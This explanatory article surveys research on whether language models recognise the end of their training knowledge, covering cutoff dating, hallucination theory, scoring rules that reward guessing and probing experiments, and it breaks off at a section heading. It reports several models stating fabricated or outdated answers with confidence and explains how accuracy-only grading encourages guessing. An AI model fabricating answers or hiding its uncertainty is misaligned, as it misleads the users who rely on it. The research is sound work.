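# Whether language models can detect the limits of their own knowledge

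## What it means for a model to reach the end of its knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text that stops at some date. If the collection ends in mid-2025, it contains no result for an election held in 2026. A user can still ask about that election just as they would about an earlier one, and the model will produce some reply. Whether the reply shows any sign of the gap is a question about self-knowledge. Researchers can test this by asking questions whose answers the model had no chance to learn.

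### How knowledge gets in and why it stops

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* explains that nobody supplies right answers at this stage and that the model picks up facts as it learns patterns. After enough sentences about Finland, "Helsinki" becomes the likely continuation of "the capital of Finland is", and in that sense the model knows the capital.

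A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, and conversations with users don't update them. Developers could keep training on newer text, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is often impractical for large models and can damage what a model learned earlier. Major updates are therefore rare, and the model's knowledge becomes outdated without any outward sign. In one of the paper's tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct was asked whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. It relied on older, laxer American limits and gave no hint that its information might be out of date. The European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge appears to end.

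A model at this stage is a base model, which only continues text. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* demonstrates this by giving two versions of a small model the same message from someone overwhelmed with work. The base version continues the message because it hasn't been trained to treat it as one side of a conversation. Post-training uses example dialogues and human feedback to turn such a model into an assistant that answers, and to teach it when to decline. Without that training, a model writes "I don't know" only where a document of that kind would probably contain those words.

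### Three dates and three questions

A model's *reported cutoff* is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Developers sometimes give two dates. Anthropic, for example, says that the training data for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model end in July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" through January 2025. The dates probably differ because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contain less about the last months before the cutoff.

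Researchers find a model's *measured cutoff* by asking it about dated facts and looking for the date after which the share of correct answers drops. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses American financial facts such as monthly inflation and share prices. It sets the cutoff at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between the model's 2015–2020 accuracy and chance. For a model with 87% accuracy in those years and a chance level of 27%, the midpoint is 57%. A rule like this gives a single date even though the decline may be gradual. The date can also differ by subject, partly because recent collections of web pages include old ones. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) reports this from work that measured how well models predicted dated text.

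The *self-reported cutoff* is the date a model gives when asked for its knowledge cutoff. A model cannot consult the records of its own training, so its answer is a prediction that depends on what its training text and post-training contained about such dates. For Grok-4, the developer xAI reports a cutoff of November 2024, and tests by Pęzik and colleagues also point to late 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when they asked it.

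Three questions follow, and they need separate answers. Where does a model's knowledge end? Does its behaviour change there? Can it say so?

A model may keep answering in the same confident tone past its measured cutoff, so that only its accuracy changes. Its answers may instead become vague or short, but this does not show that the model can identify the reason. A model that states its cutoff correctly may still behave unsuitably. Pęzik and colleagues describe models that give too early a date for the end of their knowledge and also fabricate events from long after its real end. Fabrication here means stating a specific answer as fact without any basis for it.

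Asking a model for one date is a crude way to approach the third question. Qian and colleagues instead collect a knowledge claim for every fact, which is the model's statement that it does or does not know the answer. They then find the last quarter in which the rate of claiming to know stays above half its 2015–2020 level, which can be compared directly with the measured cutoff.

### Knowing and claiming to know

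A model may or may not know a given fact, and may or may not claim to know it, which gives four combinations. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of this grid for language models. The table below illustrates them with a sailor who has just spent six months at sea without news.

| | Claims to know | Claims not to know |
|---|---|---|
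| **Knows** | Asked who was mayor when she sailed, she gives the right name. | Asked for her old phone number, she says she has forgotten it, then dials it correctly. |
| **Does not know** | Asked who is mayor today, she gives the same name, though the town has since elected someone else. | Asked who won last Sunday's match, she says she has been away and cannot know. |

Fabrications and outdated answers given in good faith belong in the lower left cell. The lower right cell holds justified abstention, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The upper right cell matters a good deal in practice. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes it as knowledge the model "does not know that it knows", and Qian and colleagues show an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5 answered that it did not know a past figure and then picked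 the correct value. Because "I don't know" reads the same in both right-hand cells, an experimenter who counts abstentions without separately testing the knowledge cannot tell which of the two cells they belong in.

That separate test needs a definition of knowing, and researchers do not share one. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as known if the model can answer correctly under at least one wording of the question. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, ask each question eight times and call the fact known if at least 75% of the valid answers are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown below that. If three of eight valid answers are right, the fact is weak by their rule, but a better wording might make it known under the first definition. The choice of definition therefore moves facts between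 rows of the table even when the model stays the same.

### Why a date is a good test of ignorance

The lower row is harder to fill because a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently. Searching the training data would settle the matter, but the data are enormous and most developers keep them private.

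An event's date can show that a model did not learn about it in training. One question from Pęzik and colleagues concerns Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, whom a gunman killed outside a New York hotel early on December 4, 2024. No text written before that morning could report the killing, so a model whose training data end in 2023 cannot have learned of it, whatever else those data contain. This is a post-cutoff question, meaning one with a definite answer that became true only after the training data ended. Future-dated prompts are a wider class that also includes, for example, the opening lines of a news story dated next year. Those lines may have no correct continuation, in which case the experimenter observes what the model does with them.

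Post-cutoff questions also look ordinary. A question about who died in a hotel shooting has the same form whether the shooting took place before or after the cutoff. Yin and colleagues instead built their test from 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe or what the fastest transport will be in 2050, and a model could learn to recognise these by their style alone. Questions about events before the cutoff also serve as a control, because a model that declines every question would score perfectly on the later events but fail on the earlier ones.

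Experimenters have other ways to write questions that a model cannot answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) use four methods to build their EHQ-3000 question set, one of which is to ask about post-cutoff events. Another is to ask about an invented person, place or scientific concept. These questions have no true answer, provided that experimenters have checked that the name really is invented. But the right response is to doubt that the thing exists, which is a different task from recognising that one has missed some news. Şenol and colleagues also write documents, black out one value in each and ask for it. The model cannot recover a value that appears nowhere else, but this tests whether it notices a gap in the document and depends very little on its memory.

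Very obscure facts come closest to ordinary gaps in knowledge, but a model may still know some of them. Aijaz and colleagues tested five models on 791,060 facts drawn from Arabic Wikipedia and found that 67–93% were unknown, depending on the model and the language of the question. Some models therefore had at least partial knowledge of as much as a third of the facts. An experimenter who assumed the models knew none of them would mark many justified answers as overconfident.

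### What can spoil the test

A question about an event after a model's training cutoff is not beyond the model's knowledge if the model can work out the answer, as it can for some events that follow a calendar. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft questions from news stories, and one of the drafts was "On what date did Cinco de Mayo fall in 2021?" They checked about 8,400 drafts by hand and kept 1,713.

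A model could score well on facts that rarely change long after its knowledge has ended. In the financial data of Qian and colleagues, repeating last month's value gives the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, and "unchanged" is the correct answer for Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions in 78% of months. The researchers drop the numerical facts on which repetition succeeds. For the rate decisions, they give equal weight to rises, cuts and no change, so always answering "unchanged" scores only a third.

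A lucky guess can be impossible to tell from leaked knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, which had a reported cutoff of October 2023. Asked when presidents Biden and Xi had met that year, the model answered that no meeting was on record. When the prompt also stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The model may have learned the date from post-training data, which developers may collect after the main collection closes. But newspapers had discussed a November visit in October, so it may have guessed. Either way, its answer depended on one line in the prompt. The paper calls reported cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee" and advises leaving a margin of a few months. For testing a model on something it cannot have learned, the safest choice is an event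 after its release, provided the developer has not changed the model since.

A finished product, such as a chatbot with web search, can hide the gap in its model's knowledge. It may answer correctly about yesterday's events, but the answer doesn't show what the model's parameters hold. Hidden instructions have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps give the model the current date and other recent information at the start of every conversation. Researchers therefore usually query a model directly with search switched off, as Şenol and colleagues did. Self-knowledge still matters when search is available because, as Pęzik and colleagues point out, the model may fail to recognise that a question depends on recent events.

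### Noticing and acting

When a model fails to run a search it needs, it may have had no signal that it lacked information, or it may have had a signal that did not affect its output. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) draw this distinction for human memory. They separate monitoring, which is how people get information about the state of their own memory, from control, which is how they act on it.

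One example of monitoring is the feeling of knowing, a person's judgement about whether they know something they cannot yet recall. Quiz-show contestants rely on it when they press the buzzer before they have recalled the answer. Such judgements are fairly accurate, but someone asked for the capital of Australia may think of Sydney and wrongly feel that they know the answer.

Control involves a confidence threshold, above which a person answers and below which they stay silent. Rewards or penalties can move this threshold. Nelson and Narens cite studies in which marijuana made people give more wrong answers and high altitude on Mount Everest made them give fewer. Both changed people's willingness to answer without changing what they knew, since their chance of recalling the right answer stayed the same.

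Abstention by a language model is likewise an act of control, and post-training can raise or lower the threshold for it. It can be only loosely related to ignorance. In tests by Aijaz and colleagues, Llama-3.1 abstained on 51.5% of the facts it did not know when asked in Arabic, but on only 5.0% when asked in English. A fabricated answer therefore does not prove that the model had no internal sign that it lacked the fact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a model may represent the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. Nor does a refusal prove that the model detected a gap in its knowledge. An assistant that has learned its reported cutoff can decline every question that mentions a later date by comparing the two dates, even if it cannot detect that it lacks the fact. Questions that leave out the date remove this shortcut.

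Monitoring is harder to observe from outside, and researchers often study it through stated confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Nelson and Narens distinguish calibration from the ability to rank one's answers from least to most reliable, because people can rank them perfectly and still be overconfident about all of them. Similarly, a model's confidence could fall from 90% on events before its cutoff to 60% on later, unpredictable ones. The model would have detected the boundary but would still be far too confident in answers it had no means of knowing.

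## What theory predicts

Statistical theory gives reason to expect a language model to fabricate when it doesn't know the answer to a question. A base model that imitates its training text well will produce some false statements about facts it had no chance to learn. Post-training could correct this, but the usual tests of finished models reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make both arguments in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, including fabrications and slips such as miscounting the letters in a word.

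### From sorting statements to writing them

The statistical argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random, and a program that has to sort the pile. Any language model can serve as that program, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The program accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly in this way must also write badly:

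error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

The proof covers two kinds of sorting mistake. When the program accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. When the program rejects true statements, the model gives part of the training text too little probability. If δ is small, the rejected statements together get about as much probability from the model as they have in the training text. But each one gets very little, so the few true ones cannot account for the total, and the rest goes to false statements.

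If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data and the only possible responses are the 365 dates, a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the program rejects every date, including the right one. It gets the valid half of the pile wrong and the false half right, so its sorting error rate is one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

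Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text helps only partly. If half the texts about such people say that the birthday is unknown, a model that fits the text will abstain half the time and otherwise name a date that is nearly always wrong. The bound falls only to about 49%. The model copies how often the writers abstained, which depends on what the writers knew.

The theorem applies to any model architecture. It assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, and those in real text should lead to more errors. The theorem is strong only when δ is small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which concerns the probabilities a model gives to written statements rather than the confidence it states. Training should keep δ small because, if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor would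 improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and early self-evaluation tests by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that base models are calibrated in related ways.

### Facts seen once and facts never seen

How much a base model can be expected to fabricate depends on how many facts its training text leaves out, which nobody can count directly. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much remains unseen from the number of items seen only once. If ten of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 10%.

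Kalai and Vempala applied this idea to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later work extends it to prompts and abstention. The result assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each answer is in effect a random draw and knowing the other answers doesn't help. Birthdays nearly meet this condition. With at least 99% probability, a model's error rate on such facts is no lower than the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus three corrections. The first is δ, the second is small when each question has many possible wrong answers, and the third shrinks as the training data grow.

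Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact minimum their formula guarantees depends on the number of training examples. With δ at zero, it is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million. Capitals of countries appear over and over, so almost none are seen only once, and models rarely get them wrong.

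The facts that appear once in the training data help estimate how many are missing from it, but they need not be the ones the model gets wrong. Even if a model memorised every birthday that appears once, the bound would still apply, because the model would make errors about the birthdays that never appear.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each word or name based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the output could contain fewer errors than the share of once-seen facts alone would suggest. In further tests, some on larger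 language models, they deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as few as 5% of the training examples, which cut false output by up to 40%. The experiments support the direction of the theory, but Miao and Kearns treat the bound only as a guide to exact rates because the size of each effect varied with the type of model and the data.

The training data contains no facts from after the cutoff, so questions about them fall outside the theorem's setting, which assumes that questions come from the same source as the training text. Kalai and colleagues remark that error rates may be even higher when that assumption fails. This is plausible for a model that keeps answering, but it isn't part of the proof. The general inequality still holds for post-cutoff questions, but training no longer gives any assurance that δ is small on them. For example, if a model replied "I don't know" to every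 question about 2027, it would make no errors, its δ would be 1, and the bound would fall below zero.

Many later events are also less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, a model may do better than chance on an election with a clear favourite. The theory therefore applies best to events that earlier text gave no hint of, such as the killing of Brian Thompson.

### Why the cutoff leaves no clear mark

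To abstain on every question about events after its cutoff, a model would need some way to recognize those questions, and learning to predict text gives it little help. All its training text was written before the cutoff, so noticing the boundary would never improve a prediction during pretraining. The training text also mentions later dates. Text written in 2024 includes economic forecasts for 2030, plans for the 2028 Olympics and novels set in 2050, and some of these sentences about the future are in the past tense. This argument is based on how training works, and it doesn't rule out that a model might pick up the boundary indirectly.

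The amount of text about each month is an imprecise guide to the training cutoff. Suppose that a month's events lead to 1,000 web pages immediately and another 200 in each later month. A month two years before the cutoff would then have 5,800 pages about it, while the last month before the cutoff would have only 1,000. The training data therefore contain less text about the most recent months, even if the developer collected everything available.

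The published support for this argument is weak. An entry called *knowledge cutoff* on a personal website states it explicitly and describes "a gradient of decreasing reliability", but gives no measurements. According to Ai2, software that removes near-duplicate pages complicates the argument because it can obscure which version of a page is in the final training data. The software might therefore keep an older copy of a page and remove one from the last month.

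If training data contains less text about the months just before the cutoff, facts from those months should more often appear once or not at all, and errors should become more common even before the cutoff. A model that inferred its cutoff from the amount of text about each month would also place it too early. Grok-4 fits this pattern, since it gave a date a year before its reported cutoff, but a model whose post-training examples mentioned an older date would also give a date that was too early.

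### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on questions it cannot answer. Whether developers train it to do so depends partly on how they measure success. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which a response admitting ignorance could score lower than one with factual errors.

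The effect appears in the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and rarely abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

A different scoring rule removes the advantage. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

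c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. So a model that wants the highest score should answer when it is more than t confident and abstain when it is less.

Suppose a model is asked a four-option question about events after its training cutoff and has no information about the answer. If it guesses, it has a 0.25 chance of being right. Abstaining always scores 0. Under plain grading, where t is 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so guessing scores 0.25 on average. When t is one half, a wrong answer loses one point, so guessing scores 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5, on average.

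| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.5 |

The rule allows a model to answer some questions about events after its training cutoff. For example, a model with a well-founded 60% confidence in the winner of an election should answer at a threshold of 0.5, where it can expect to gain 0.2 points, and abstain at 0.75, where it could expect to lose 0.6 points by answering.

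Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the scoring rule so that a model can adjust to it. When they told two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its errors rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its additional answers were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been well judged. The instruction changed the model's willingness to answer, an example of what Nelson and Narens call control, but presumably not its knowledge.

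In February 2026 the team ran the same questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the rule stated. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. These questions concern obscure facts, and models may behave differently when the missing fact is recent.

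The incentive argument explains why a developer who chose between models by accuracy would favour the one that guesses. It explains little about how strongly accuracy scores shaped any actual model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of these questions and lost accuracy by doing so. Şenol and colleagues found that composite scores for honesty about the limits of knowledge ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models, although the industry that produced them relies on much the same tests.

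### Must a model fabricate?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model can avoid every error by always abstaining or by reproducing true training texts word for word. The theorem places no meaningful limit on such models because they would predict text poorly. The word "calibrated" can be confusing here because a model that regards all 365 birthdays as equally likely, and therefore replies that it does not know, has a reasonable estimate of its own chances of being right. It is miscalibrated only in the theorem's sense, because its replies no longer occur as often as they would in the training text. Post-training can produce that kind of miscalibration, and the *Nature* version accordingly treats hallucination as a product of training objectives and incentives, not as an inherent defect.

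Giving up calibration does not by itself stop a model from producing falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the requirement and ask only whether a model ever produces a statement that is absent from its training data, which they call innovation. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. A model that innovates will then almost certainly produce falsehoods. Whether it spreads its guesses over all 365 dates or settles on one, it will nearly always be wrong. Only a model that never innovates avoids this problem. Such a model can still abstain, since any large collection of text contains the sentence "I don't know". The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is strong, and it fails for events that earlier news makes probable.

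In practice, the bounds cannot be used to work out how often a particular model errs. They give a minimum error rate for base models, but the public mostly uses assistants. Calculating that minimum also requires the training data, which most developers keep private. The minimum can also be far below the real rate. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, such as authors' web pages and other works' reference lists, so the share of references that appear only once in the training data should be low. Models have nevertheless been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles, which would cause errors unrelated to missing facts. In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, like the 2025 paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical".

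### Predictions that experiments can test

The theory implies that a base model should respond to questions about events after its training cutoff in much the same way as to questions about earlier events. It should answer where similar text would give an answer, and its accuracy on unpredictable events after the cutoff should drop to about chance. If a base model instead began to abstain on undated questions about events just after its measured cutoff, that would be evidence that pretraining had taught it something about the cutoff.

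A language model could write a specific, confident-sounding answer while its probabilities show that it has no basis for one. On a four-option question about an event it has no information about, a well-calibrated base model should give each option about 25%, and its answers should vary when researchers repeat the question. If the probabilities instead favour a single wrong option, such as last year's winner, the model is treating old information as current, and a test that relies on low confidence will miss the error.

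If the thinning argument is right, accuracy should fall gradually before the cutoff, and much of this loss should disappear when researchers compare facts that appear equally often in the training data. They can make this comparison only with models whose training data are public. Models should also tend to report a cutoff that is too early, though post-training that teaches them the correct date could remove this error without changing what they know.

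Stated scoring rules can test whether a model can distinguish facts it knows from facts it doesn't. As the threshold rises from 0 to 0.5, a model with a usable signal should stop answering unpredictable questions about events after its training cutoff, but keep answering questions about earlier events when it knows the answers. A model that has only learned to be more cautious would reduce its answers to both kinds of question by a similar amount.

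## Continuing a sentence dated past the cutoff

A base model only continues text, so the most direct way to test it is to give it the beginning of a sentence dated after its cutoff and measure the probability of each possible next word. Researchers have mostly done this with models whose training data are public or well documented, so that they can check where the data end. The experiments show that base models respond to dates near the end of their training data, but provide much less evidence that the models detect which facts they lack.

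### Putting dates in front of training text

Training text is rarely labeled with its date. One article may say that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and another that he plays for the Lakers, with nothing to show which is newer. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) added the year to the text. They took a million news articles from each year, hid names and dates in the sentences, and trained a model called T5 to fill the gaps. One version had a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each training sentence, while another used the same sentences without it. They trained both versions on articles from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on questions about those years and about 2019 and 2020.

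Both versions did worse on the later years. On facts that change, such as which team a footballer plays for, the dated version scored 29.6 out of 100 for 2010–2018 and 22.2 for 2019–2020, while the undated version fell from 28.1 to 19.8. Neither could give the new answer when a fact had changed after the training period. The dated version did better than the undated one on the later years because it more often kept to answers that were still true.

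Dhingra and colleagues also tested whether the models became less certain about facts that were likely to change. They wrote 86 sentences set in future years, each with a large American city or a country as its answer, and measured how widely a model spread its probability over the possible answers. The spread should be wider for the location of the NBA All-Star Game, which moves every year, than for the location of the Space Needle. Both versions trained on news did show a wider spread for frequently changing facts, and the spread grew as the year in the sentence moved further into the future. A T5 model without the news training stayed confident for every type of fact.

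This is early evidence that a model's confidence can drop for later years even without training to express doubt. But the sentences named the year, and beyond 2022 the dated version also became less certain about facts that never change, so it may have been responding partly to an unfamiliar date. Dhingra and colleagues add that their 86 sentences may be a biased sample, and that the spread also depends on how many answers are plausible.

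### Surprise at later text

Other experiments measure how well a model predicts dated documents, usually by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) applied this to 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles. They collected monthly versions of each article from April 2016 to April 2023 and looked for the month whose versions had the lowest average perplexity. Those versions are the closest to the model's training data, so that month serves as the model's measured cutoff for Wikipedia. They also tested *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication, where perplexity should rise after the training data end.

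The method worked well on models trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text. Their perplexity was lowest for Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile, and it rose for newspaper articles from early 2020, when the Pile's web pages end. But the perplexity of a model called RedPajama was lowest for mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

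Because RedPajama's data are public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. Many came from web crawls, which are automated collections of pages, and a new crawl contains many old pages. The software meant to remove repeated copies missed many of them. In other training collections, such software kept pairs of articles that differed only in their spacing or footnote numbers. In RedPajama's data, an article about the actor Adam Sandler appeared ten times word for word. Articles in the 2023 copy of Wikipedia typically appeared only once, so the older versions outnumbered them.

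The Pile avoided this problem partly because it included the same copy of Wikipedia three times. For a model trained on the Pile without these repeats, the sharp minimum disappeared and the measured cutoff moved earlier. Leftover copies, like the shortage of text about recent months, can therefore make a model's knowledge seem older than its reported cutoff. Cheng and colleagues also found early cutoffs in some models trained on private data, but Marone told Ai2 that the team could not verify those results.

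Models trained only on text from before a chosen date give a cleaner test. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and found that the trend in perplexity reversed at each model's cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained only on old text predicted the descriptions less well from around their cutoffs onwards, while results for a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed fairly flat. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford report a similar decline for a model trained on text from before 1931.

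Even these collections contain some text from after the cutoff. The 1913 model gave correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to later volumes of long-running series, which had passed the filter because their records gave the year the series began.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, shows most clearly that surprise depends on which periods the training text covers. Liu trained two small models on classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840, and gave one of them an extra 2.7% of text, mainly court records and books from later reigns. Liu then tested both on a history of the Qing dynasty that neither had been trained on. They predicted its account of every decade up to the 1810s about equally well. From the 1820s, where the added court records begin, the model without the extra text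 did worse, by 7% at first and by 10–20% from the 1840s.

Surprise therefore depended on how well the sources covered each decade. Judged by surprise, the smaller collection also appeared to end nearer 1820 than 1840, because the court chronicles that made up much of its Qing material stopped in 1820. Liu concludes that the shape of such a curve is not enough on its own to date a model.

Perplexity, which researchers calculate from a model's probabilities, can help show where the model's knowledge ends, but it need not affect what the model writes. The programming tool Claude Code came out in February 2025. When one of Yan and colleagues' models, with training data ending before 2025, was asked "What is Claude Code?", it invented an answer.

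### The year implied by a verb

People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2050 there will be", so the verb a model predicts after a year shows whether it treats that year as past. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the words "In [year] there" with different years filled in. For each year, they compared the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first at which the past-tense verbs are less likely than the others.

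The probabilities in this table are invented to show the procedure.

| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 2021 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 2022 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 2024 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 2030 | 0.04 | 0.91 |

The past tense is more probable than the present and future combined for 2022 but less probable for 2023, so this imaginary model's implied year is 2023. Present and future verbs count together because English often uses the present for planned events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In the real tests, the five verbs together accounted for over 90% of the probability on average.

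Across 13 base models, the implied year was off by an average of 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The surprise method, using Wikipedia articles, was off by an average of 2.71 years for the same models. Eight implied years were too early, four were right and one was too late, which fits the prediction that models should tend to place their cutoff too early.

The comparison makes the tense method look somewhat better than it should. Cheng and colleagues designed their method to date the Wikipedia text in a model's training data, so its four-year error for RedPajama is largely a correct finding that the data contained old copies of Wikipedia. The 13 models also had cutoffs in only two years, 2020 and 2023, and always answering 2023 would have given an average error of 1.15 years. The tense method did separate the two groups, giving 2019 or 2020 for the older models and 2021 to 2024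 for the newer ones, but these results can't show how precisely it would date a model with a cutoff in another year.

The change of tense also appeared with other wordings, including sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The city was crowded in [year]". Adding a month to the original prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. Over half of the total error in that test came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose public training data end in December 2023. The original prompt gave an implied year of 2024 for this model, but the version with months gave January 2029. The average error for the other twelve models was under five months.

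### Where the two years come from

OLMo2's training had two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on selected material. The implied year stayed fairly stable within each stage but moved between them, from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the seven-billion-parameter model.

van Adrichem and colleagues then counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training data. The counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. A model can therefore acquire an implied year by reproducing patterns of words. Choosing the right tense, unlike noticing the cutoff, helps a model predict its training text. Because writers use the past tense for years that are over, their verbs carry a trace of when they were writing.

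The year a model states when asked has a different origin. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is". Before post-training, the smaller OLMo2's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model gave its chosen year a probability of about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example dialogues, it answered 2023 every time, with an average probability of 60%.

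To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but the year was 2021. When they added 200 to the years in the examples, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions had made the answers consistent, and the dates in the examples helped determine the year. This shows how easily post-training can supply such a date, although a stated current year is not quite the same as a self-reported cutoff.

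### A direction for past and future

The researchers also looked for the implied year in OLMo2-7B's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a token. A direction is a weighted sum of these numbers. If one direction carries the information that determines the tense, swapping its value between two prompts should change the verb. For example, a model reading "In 1960, there" with the value from "In 2040, there" should switch from "was" to "will".

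van Adrichem and colleagues found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Swaps along a random direction gave the expected verb only 14% of the time, which was the share of pairs where both years called for the same tense anyway. The search found nothing in a network with random parameters. This is good evidence that the direction helps to cause the choice of verb and does not merely accompany it.

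Another control shows that the direction may represent very little. The researchers took values from numbers in sums, such as 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", and inserted them into the sentences about years. In several early layers, over 90% of these swaps produced the tense that would fit if the number were a year. The effect faded in later layers, where the direction seems to become more specific to dates. None of these tests involves a fact that the model lacks, though other researchers have looked inside networks for signals tied to particular facts.

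The stated year had no such consistent location. When the researchers switched off small parts of the network, the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question. The most influential token was often the first one, even when it had nothing to do with time.

### Changing one year without the other

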